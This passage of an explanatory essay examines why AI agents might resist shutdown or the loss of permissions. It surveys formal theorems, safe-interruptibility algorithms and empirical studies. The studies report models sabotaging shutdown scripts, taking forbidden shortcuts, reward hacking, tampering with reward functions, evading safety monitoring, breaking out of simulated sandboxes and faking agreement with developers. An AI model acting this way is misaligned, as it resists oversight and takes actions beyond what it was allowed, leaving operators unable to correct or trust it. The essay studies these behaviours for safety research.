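Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" is vague, and two groups of theorems are attempts to make it precise. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. They define a state's power as roughly the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from it, taken over many possible reward functions. They represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave.

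Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the shutdown state's reward, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there can pick the better of the two. Its power is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random numbers.

The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. The rewards in any reward function can be reassigned among the states in different ways. An optimal agent can end up outside the shutdown state under at least as many of these reassignments as it can end up in it, and under strictly more if there are two or more other states where it could stay. For example, if an agent could stay forever in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a different reward, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards.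 Shutdown gets the largest reward in only 6 of them, so an optimal agent avoids it in the other 18. With a thousand such states, it would avoid shutdown in 999 cases out of 1,000.

The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally and can observe the whole state of its world. Real agents do neither. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than pick one at random. Clark reports that Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) later argued for a similar tendency in agents that learn a goal compatible with their training, but their argument still assumes that training produces a goal.

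Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by counting reward functions, since an actual agent has one set of values and acts on those. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but then the number of states no longer shows that agents avoid shutdown either.

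This seems a good objection to predicting what an agent with unknown goals will do. It is a weaker objection to the four-premise argument about an agent with a known mission, because we can tell without counting reward functions that an agent defending a network does worse without access to it.

### What Thornley proves

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) starts from the agent's preferences rather than from a count of goals. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems show why this combination is hard to get. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the first theorem in detail.

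The agent can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability $g$. It can try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to $f$, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to $h$. Let $U$ be the prospect the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and $P$ the prospect if someone presses it. Then:

- leaving the button alone gives $P$ with probability $g$ and $U$ with probability $1-g$;
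- preventing gives $P$ with probability $f$ and $U$ with probability $1-f$.

Since $f$ is smaller than $g$, preventing the pressing makes $U$ more likely. An agent that prefers $U$ to $P$ will therefore choose to prevent it, and an agent that prefers $P$ will choose to cause it.

The theorem rests on six assumptions. Four concern the consistency of the agent's preferences: how it ranks two options doesn't depend on which others are available, its rankings are transitive, it prefers a higher chance of a better prospect, and it doesn't mind swapping one prospect for another that it ranks equally. The fifth is that the agent plans by working backwards from what it expects to do later. The sixth is that it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows. This last assumption is the easiest to question. People care about how they get things as well as what they get,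 and designers might be able to train an agent to do the same.

The theorem is also easy to apply when the agent can choose whether to prevent shutdown without sacrificing anything. Thornley's later results deal with agents that will make sacrifices to influence the button. *The Law of Stop* describes a trade-off that these results expose. Some properties that make an agent useful, such as patience and the ability to discriminate between options, can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. A patient agent gives more weight to what it could do after the moment of shutdown, so it will sacrifice more to avoid shutdown. The exception is when manipulating the button always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would make, which is premise 4 again.

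Thorstad answers with a story about his dog. The dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when Thorstad asks. Without a request, he prefers to eat it, but he may prefer to drop it once asked. An agent could likewise prefer to continue its mission in general but prefer to stop once its operator tells it to. Still, a dog that drops things on request might prefer not to be asked, and a clever one might learn to eat where Thorstad can't see.

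### Objections to the premises

Thorstad objects to premise 1 on the grounds that agents have more than one goal. He writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an agent that defends a network may also value following instructions. Knowing that authority would help with one of its goals isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. To get from "this would help" to "many agents will probably pursue this", Bostrom needs to explain how agents weigh their goals against one another.

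This is a serious objection to using the argument as a prediction. Defenders can reply that the incentive still exists when something outweighs it, and could determine what the agent does when the stakes are higher. Thorstad's main target is also a stronger claim than the four premises, namely that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks nobody has shown this. An agent that kept its firewall access for an hour after its operator wanted it back would fall far short of that, but the delay would still matter to the operator.

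Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) challenges the generality of premise 2. Gallow asks what we should expect of a rational agent with randomly picked desires. He finds some biases, including towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later, but they don't guarantee anything. He finds no bias towards survival and wouldn't give it "better than even odds". Clark replies that survival doesn't need a general bias. If a particular goal takes time to achieve, an agent that shuts down too early fails to achieve it, whatever agents with random desires would do.

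Clark's reply works for an agent with an assigned mission, because the operator knows roughly what the goal is. Gallow's objection remains strong against confident claims about an agent whose real goals nobody knows, including one that picked up unintended goals in training. Clark also concedes that the argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it yields "an incentive, not a prediction".

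Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the argument and limits the rest. He too considers an agent with random goals. If one position offers every gamble that another offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. Survival fits this description, at least roughly, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed.

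But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all the resulting positions in a way that predicts the choices of agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth is certain of a satisfactory result in the first position, but has only a 5/6 chance of one in the second. An agent that wants just one of the outcomes has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second. So neither position gives more power in a sense that lets us predict which one an agent will choose.

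Tarsney's discussion of the drawbacks of seeking power bears on premise 4. Agents with a good chance of near-absolute power would benefit greatly from it, whatever their goals. But in a world with many powerful parties, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options, the general argument may predict little. Agents might also be averse to seeking power in itself, though Tarsney thinks that someone who knew nothing of an agent's goals would have no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction. An agent on a military network operates among many powerful parties, and keeping one permission would bring it nowhere near absolute power. Its incentive to keep the permission is therefore only as large as the difference the permission makes to its mission.

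### Losing part of an authority

Most of this literature is about shutdown, but operators will often want to remove one permission and leave the agent running. The argument extends to this case and is in some ways simpler here. An agent can always choose not to use a permission, so removing one without giving anything in return can only shrink the agent's options, which fits Tarsney's condition well. If the operator exchanges one permission for another, Tarsney's result about incomplete rankings applies instead, and the agent's preference depends on its goal.

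Thornley's first theorem applies most directly to the loss of permissions. The step from preferring $U$ to choosing "prevent" doesn't require the button to cause a shutdown, so $P$ could equally be the prospect of continuing with fewer permissions. Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown doesn't apply, since an agent that has lost one permission isn't stuck in a state it can never leave. They also proved a related theorem that keeping more options open tends to be optimal, but it requires symmetries that real environments may lack.

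The incentive is usually smaller when the agent would lose only part of its authority. If losing one permission would lower the air base agent's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8, a 20% chance of losing it gives an incentive of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The agent has no such incentive to keep a permission that the mission doesn't need.

After a partial revocation, however, the agent is still running and can still plan. It may find another way to reach the result that the officer's decision was meant to block, without interfering with the decision itself. Chin (2026) notes in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that developers want agents to be persistent, because an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless on a long project. Persistence becomes a problem when an agent treats a human decision as one more setback. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko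 (2026) tested ten models and found shortcuts of this general kind in 5.1% of runs. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when they blocked the permitted route. They caution that taking a shortcut doesn't by itself show why the model did so.

The same reasoning gives an agent an incentive to widen its authority. If a permission that the operator never granted would help the mission, premise 2 holds for that permission too. Whether the agent has reason to seek it then depends, as before, on the drawbacks of getting it.

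### Deadlines

A deadline limits the incentive because the agent has no use for authority once its goal is complete. Suppose that the air base agent's mission lasts 72 hours and that the harm from losing its authority is proportional to the time left. The harm from certain revocation is then 0.6 at the start, 0.6 × 12/72 = 0.1 at hour 60, and zero at hour 72. If the goal were to protect the base indefinitely, the harm would not shrink over time, and the agent would have a reason to seek a renewal when its 72 hours of authority ran out.

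A deadline can also strengthen an agent's incentive to keep its authority until the deadline passes. Suppose that the officer wants to suspend an agent for six hours to check its work. An agent with an open-ended research task loses little, because it can carry on afterwards, but an agent that must finish within those six hours will fail at its task. A short deadline therefore reduces how long the incentive lasts, but it can give the agent as much reason to avoid a temporary suspension as a permanent one.

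The deadline helps only if it is part of the agent's goal. If the operator's instructions include an end date but the goal does not, the agent has the same incentives as one without a deadline.

### A goal that includes obeying the operator

Even if obeying revocation orders is part of an agent's goal, the agent may still have a reason to prevent such an order from being given. Suppose that the air base agent gives so much weight to obeying these orders that it would never disobey one. Once the officer gives the order, the agent has no reason to keep using its authority. But if no order comes, the agent has a 0.9 chance of success and has disobeyed nobody, so preventing the order is still worth up to 0.12.

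*Human Control* (2023) accounts for this problem by giving the agent two decisions in its model of shutdown. The agent first takes an action that can influence the human, the human then decides whether to ask for shutdown, and the agent decides whether to obey. The model also separates the decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which is complete only when any sub-agents have shut down too. An agent could therefore obey every order it received and still be hard to control, for example because it had misled the officer about how well its work was going. Soares and colleagues' requirements against manipulation and deception cover such deception, but a rule to obey orders does not.

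A goal of doing what the operator wants differs from a goal of obeying orders. If the agent has the first goal and the officer no longer wants it to isolate machines, isolating them no longer serves that goal, and premise 2 fails. Misleading the officer to avoid an order would not serve the goal either, assuming that the officer wants accurate reports. An agent that is sure it knows what the officer really wants may still treat the order as a mistake, as in the off-switch game. At the air base, an intruder might also forge a revocation order, and an agent that obeyed every such order would be easy to disarm. The agent therefore has to judge whether an order really comes from the officer, and a strong goal of keeping intruders out gives it a reason to doubt genuine orders.

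## How training could teach an agent to resist without such a reason

An agent can also resist revocation out of something like habit. A learned tendency is a pattern of behaviour that training leaves in a system, and it may appear even when it serves no current goal. Similarly, a person who has just moved house may drive to the old address after work.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that in February 2026 a model in training began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments. Some of its training tasks had mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote the notes on tasks that did not mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove this and similar habits.

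A learned tendency is part of the agent itself, whereas an incentive comes from the agent's goal and situation, so an agent can have one without the other. Training may have taught the air base agent to give up any permission on request, even one that its mission needs. Or the agent may have no use for its permissions because the mission is over, but still look for another way in when the firewall blocks a command, because doing so often worked in training. Giving the agent less notice would weaken an incentive but might not affect a tendency, which usually only the developer can train away.

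### How reward shapes behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict vast amounts of text. They then train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

None of this requires the model to aim at high scores. *Reward is not the optimization target* reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that, for example, reliably prefers reward without pizza to pizza without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza might just learn to eat pizza, without seeking reward.

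But training can also produce a goal, which gives the agent incentives. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification. Training and incentives can therefore both help explain the same act of resistance.

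### Reward for persistence

Suppose an agent is being trained to install programs, and a download fails because a server is down. The agent earns reward if it finds another server but not if it gives up. Over thousands of such tasks, training strengthens something like the rule "when blocked, look for another way". But an error from a faulty server can look much like one from a server whose owner has just withdrawn the agent's permission. Unless some tasks reward stopping, training doesn't teach the agent to tell the two apart.

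Anthropic sees a similar pressure in tests of cybersecurity skill, which favour persistence and creativity in working around obstacles. It warns that when a task has no solution, agents often look for other ways to complete it and may go beyond what the test allows.

The shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded fit this pattern. In 74 of the 83 cases where a model clearly took a shortcut to finish its task, it had tried the official route first. A habit of persistence would produce this sequence, but so would a planner with an incentive, because it has little reason to break a rule until the official route fails.

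### Tasks that reward cheating

If a program checks an agent's code with a few fixed tests, the agent may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking. Some faulty tasks can't be passed any other way, so honest attempts at them never earn reward. Anthropic has found that tasks with these faults contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what the agent's developers intend.

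The evidence that cheating on small tasks spreads to more serious misbehaviour is mixed. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained four models on over a thousand examples of harmless cheating, on tasks such as writing poetry and simple functions. The models went on to cheat in new ways, and in some cases they misbehaved more seriously, such as by evading shutdown. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, found that a version of GPT-4o trained on reward hacking scored 0% on its main measure of misalignment, the same as a version without that training. But the study also found more activity in an internal feature that it associates with a toxic persona, which it suggests could serve as an early warning.

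An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 may help explain the difference. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a model that learned to cheat on Anthropic's real coding tasks began, at the same point in training, to sabotage research and fake agreement with its developers' aims. When the training presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the other misbehaviour. One reading is that cheating teaches a model to be the kind of system that breaks rules only if the cheating is against instructions. If so, the effect of a faulty task depends partly on what the model was told about it.

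### Anthropic's 80 exploitable environments

In August 2026 Anthropic reported on an experiment in which it deliberately trained a large model, in the same class as its Claude Opus models, on faulty tasks. It used 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments, each consisting of a task, the surroundings in which the agent acts, and a way of scoring the result. In each environment, either a model had already cheated during a real training run or a quality review had found that cheating was possible.

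Anthropic then tested the model in various scenarios, some based on real security incidents from that summer. Another language model simulated every tool response, so the tested model could not affect real systems. The tested model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and to attack simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and others. It would tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, would give advice on making biological weapons. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

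Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none of them misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic concluded that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take long sequences of potentially harmful actions to succeed at a task.

The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the added training caused the change. It doesn't alone show that the cheating was responsible, since any further reinforcement learning might have had some effect. The public models make that explanation less likely, because Anthropic had also trained them with reinforcement learning, on environments it had tried to screen for such faults. But those models differed in other ways too, including having received alignment training, which Anthropic found can substantially reduce reward hacking.

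Anthropic describes the trained model as strongly motivated to achieve high scores, which sounds more like a goal than a habit. If so, the model had an incentive to get around monitoring, because monitoring kept it from scoring higher. An operator who considered only the assigned mission would miss such an incentive. The air base officer might withdraw a permission that was no longer needed for the mission and expect no resistance, even though the agent still needed it to score well.

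When Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It doesn't consider cheating the only cause of misalignment, or of that summer's incidents. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment as severe as those incidents revealed. It has since added a test in which a misconfigured security exercise has no permitted solution.

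### Stories about AI and accidental lessons

Language models learn from text that includes fiction in which AIs fight being switched off. A model told that it is an AI facing shutdown may continue the story as that fiction does. Testing how much such fiction contributes is hard because it would require retraining a large model without it. But developers can test whether training on a small amount of new text changes how a model treats its own continued operation.

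In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on single questions and answers. One answer to "Are you alive?" denied that the model was biologically alive, then said its continued operation mattered because shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. A second version of the training data kept the practical reasons for continuing but removed the model's personal stake. The researchers tested the models in conversations of up to eight turns, using 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Training data that included the personal stake produced the strongest self-preserving behaviour. In one conversation, a model acting as a university help-desk assistant scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation during an account migration. It argued clearly for its own continuation but did not refuse or deceive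 anyone.

Imitation can also help the operator. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on stories of AIs behaving well reduced misbehaviour.

Training text can affect answers about shutdown without mentioning AI. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for ordinary-looking training data with unexpected effects on behaviour. It produced 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 questions and answers, for eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Only eight of the 64 datasets the researchers examined more closely targeted shutdown resistance, but 67% of the 64 increased it.

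Ye and colleagues suspect that scores for shutdown resistance rose because further training made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often answered with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. A model can therefore score higher without acquiring any concern for its own survival. The effects were often small, some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training, and all the tests used single answers rather than agents carrying out tasks.

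### Interruptions that a learner comes to avoid

Stopping an agent can teach it to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which matters more to its owner. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, outside work therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside.

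An agent can learn to disable its off switch by averaging its rewards, without knowing what an off switch is. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test where this can happen. The agent has to pass through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the run. A button on a longer path turns the stopping mechanism off. The agent loses a point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, so it earns the most on average by pressing the button first.

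#### Separating the interruption from the task

Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if the interruptions were no part of its task. They begin by changing what an interruption is. Instead of having the world stop the robot, they have the robot temporarily follow a different policy, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. If $\pi$ is the robot's own policy and $\pi^{INT}$ the interruption policy, the robot takes action $a$ after history $h$ with probability

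$$\theta\, I(h)\, \pi^{INT}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1 - \theta\, I(h)\bigr)\, \pi(a \mid h).$$

The function $I(h)$ gives the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent the signal. The number $\theta$ limits how often the robot then obeys. $\theta$ has to start below 1, because if people always stopped the robot when it was outside, it could never learn what outside work is worth. It then rises towards 1 as the robot learns.

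This means the off switch sometimes fails during early training. One schedule that satisfies the proof's conditions sets $\theta = 1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the robot has been in the same state. After 100 visits the robot would still ignore one order in ten, and after 10,000 visits one in a hundred. Such failures may be acceptable in a simulator but would be alarming near people.

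A learner is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, its own policy still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that designers can make any policy interruptible by overriding it. However, the overriding may change what the agent learns.

#### Why Q-learning is unaffected and Sarsa is not

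Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. They differ in how they estimate that second part:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

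Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the action the robot takes, which may be the one the interruption forces on it.

Once the warehouse robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0, ignoring the discount. Q-learning values going outside at 1, because carrying a box is the best next action even when rain prevents it. Sarsa averages over the actions that follow and values going outside at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Since sorting boxes is worth 0.6, the robot goes out under Q-learning and stays in under Sarsa.

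A small change repairs Sarsa: when someone interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version, which they call Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible. Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is not a reliable alternative, since it can introduce a bias of its own. For instance, if people always stop a robot just before it falls off a cliff, deleting those runs removes the evidence that the edge is dangerous.

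Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent, which learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible in a weaker sense. They offer this as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. Safe interruptibility removes premise 3 of the four-premise argument, because the agent does not take future interruptions into account. This is harder to arrange for an agent that can read its operator's messages. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case in which an agent gets advance notice of an interruption, and suspect it may need a completely different solution.

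#### What determines which algorithms resist

Orseau and Armstrong's proof relies on Q-learning being off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another. Leike and colleagues likewise contrasted off-policy algorithms with on-policy ones, such as Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction does not predict which algorithms ignore interruptions. For example, a version of Sarsa much like Safe Sarsa is on-policy but ignores them. An algorithm's response to interruptions depends instead on whether its estimates account for the difference between the action the agent chose and the action it carried out.

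In tests on a version of the off-switch grid, Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary method, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward, learned to disable it.

The results reversed on a second grid, where the agent could drink whisky for a small reward but would then move at random. The two algorithms that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores harmful changes, so protecting against learned resistance can make an agent less likely to avoid damage to itself.

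In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent before the real task and stopped it if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. The evolutionary method found a policy that did the task properly in simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. The method kept whatever earned the most reward, without planning or reasoning about the supervisor. The result breaks assumption 5 about off switches, that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use.

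Developers commonly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the whole policy towards higher reward. Leike and colleagues list these among the methods that are not safely interruptible unless modified, though a simple modification sometimes helps. The grid experiments show that interruptions can teach an agent to resist, but they don't show that this has happened to any language-model agent. It would require interruptions during training that reduce the agent's reward. A developer could avoid the problem by never interrupting the agent in training, but the agent would then get no practice in stopping.

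### Does reinforcement learning increase such behaviour?

If reinforcement learning in general pushed models towards self-preservation, more of it should make self-preserving behaviour more common. Some early evidence seemed to support this. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards models based on human judgments of their answers. The 2026 paper cautions that expressing this preference on a test doesn't demonstrate a goal of self-preservation.

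Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one open model, OLMo-3, through its training. Its developers released copies of the model, known as checkpoints, from successive stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained the model to favour better answers over worse ones, and then used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

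The researchers gave 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version the same 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval test. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. The "instrumental rate" is the share of answers that scored at least 0.5.

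| Stage of training | Instrumental rate |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 100 | 36.8% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% |
| Step 1,050 | 18.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a decline. Most of the rise came during preference training, before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may be partly chance, since the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275, each with a margin of error of at least about 10 points. The decline is more convincing, because 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental answers between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, while only 3 started to. In a larger OLMo-3 model, tested only at those two stages, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

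The measure has serious limits. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The model described what it would do but had no tools to do it. The researchers also capped answers at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, so if the cap included that reasoning, it may have cut off some later answers before they reached a plan. Alparslan and colleagues also note that a model that mentions strategic deception less may have become less inclined to deceive, or only less inclined to express it.

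Even so, the result is evidence against the simple claim that reinforcement learning makes models more instrumental. It is consistent with Anthropic's experiment because OLMo-3 earned reward for correct answers to problems that gave it little use for extra power, whereas Anthropic chose its 80 environments because a model could earn reward in them by cheating. What the training rewards probably matters more than the amount of training.

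### Telling the explanations apart

The agent may also have resisted because it misunderstood its instructions, rather than because of an incentive or a habit. If an operator says "finish the report" and later "you may be shut down", an agent that carries on may have taken the first instruction as the more important one. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| What changes | If an incentive explains it | If a learned tendency explains it | If ambiguous instructions explain it |
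|---|---|---|---|
| The authority matters more to the task | Resistance increases | Little change, unless training rewarded resistance in such cases | Little change |
| The agent has no use for the authority | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue | Depends on the wording |
| The situation is unlike training | Resistance carries over | Resistance weakens | Depends on the wording |
| The situation resembles training, but resistance is useless | No resistance | Resistance may appear | Depends on the wording |
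| The operator states that stopping takes priority | Resistance continues, unless obeying is part of the goal | Resistance continues, unless training taught the agent to heed such statements | Resistance stops |

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied several of these things separately and found some support for each explanation. When a shortcut was permitted, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was useless for the task, as the incentive explanation predicts. Telling models that success was critical made no difference, but this is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems, because the official route was open in those tests and a shortcut adds little to a task that the agent can finish anyway. Models took shortcuts 4.8 points more often when the rules were vague, which suggests that ambiguity also plays a part.

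The differences between models suggest that training affects whether an agent takes shortcuts. Gemini 3 Flash took them in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. All four had the same tasks and available shortcuts. If they also had the same goal, they had the same incentive to take shortcuts, and training presumably determined whether they did.

The predictions overlap most where training rewarded useful behaviour. An agent that learned to persist on tasks where persistence was useful will tend to persist where it is useful, so its habit will look like a response to an incentive.

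A clear statement of priority is also a one-sided test of whether ambiguity explains the behavior. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the researchers blocked the official route, and the models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18. Ambiguity can't easily explain those 4, but it doesn't necessarily explain the drop either, because a reminder would also work on an agent that gives some weight to obedience or that training has taught to respond to reminders.

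The clearest evidence of a learned tendency would be an agent that resists losing a permission it has no use for. The clearest evidence of an incentive would be an agent that, in a situation very different from anything in its training, readily gives up useless permissions but resists losing useful ones. It is hard to know when a situation is different enough. Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to read training datasets and pick a behaviour that each one would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

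## Experiments that tell agents to stop in the middle of a task

Since 2025, several research groups have told AI agents to stop in the middle of a task. Their experiments test two assumptions behind the off switch: that a system does not change its behaviour because a stop is coming (assumption 1), and that its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use (assumption 5). The experiments also help to separate the three explanations of resistance (an incentive, a learned tendency and ambiguous instructions).

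### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems, and that OpenAI's o3 did so often. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) repeated the experiment, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find out why. The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. After its third request, it received a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. To comply, it had to make that request anyway and lose the chance to submit its answers.

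The researchers varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Instructions and situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown before the warning | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| A statement that complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
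| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted any action other than the immediate request as non-compliance, including submitting answers early or saving them, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. Still, in some of the runs that failed despite advance notice, Gemini tried to disable the shutdown program.

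The last row is a control in which no work remained. It is evidence against a learned tendency to avoid shutdown as such, which might have appeared even with no work left, but not against a habit of continuing unfinished work. It also can't distinguish between ambiguity and an incentive as explanations, because both predict compliance once shutdown no longer interferes with the task.

The threat to wipe the model tests only whether it gives separate weight to its own survival. A model whose only goal is to submit its answers loses that chance in an ordinary shutdown too, so the threat gives it no extra reason to avoid shutdown. If Gemini did give its survival separate weight, either the weight was too small to show in the results or Gemini didn't believe the threat.

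OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. A perfect score over 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the researchers expected that resistance could return in a modified version of the test. Their clarified message both stated the priority and told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped responding, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from a clearer description of what complying meant.

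### Ambiguity or an incentive?

Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. One reader objected in the comments under the study that if shutdown would prevent a model from achieving its goal, the model can work out that staying on is useful, and an explicit instruction may just outweigh that reasoning. Perfect compliance would then show that the model gives more weight to instructions than to finishing the task, not that it had no reason to resist. The reader added that such an instruction fixes one behaviour at a time, and that nobody can list every unwanted behaviour in advance.

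A member of the team replied by separating two kinds of instrumental reasoning. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its current task. In the general kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The team member thought that instruction-following and the narrow kind explained everything in the experiment. The reader answered that a model can be dangerous without the general kind, because if it concludes anew in every session that staying on is useful, it will resist shutdown in every session.

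The team member and the reader disagreed mainly about control. The team member thought the worst long-term risks were fairly tractable if an operator can write that being turned off takes precedence and the model obeys. The reader expected instrumental reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubted that such instructions would still work.

Another reader thought the version with advance notice was hardly ambiguous. If a teacher sets a quiz and says to let anyone who comes for your pen take it, you don't hide the pen. The researchers offered an escape room as a better comparison, where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game and the player assumes the voice is part of the puzzle. As some evidence for this, they reported that in 89% of the runs that failed despite advance notice, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown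 message was part of the real challenge.

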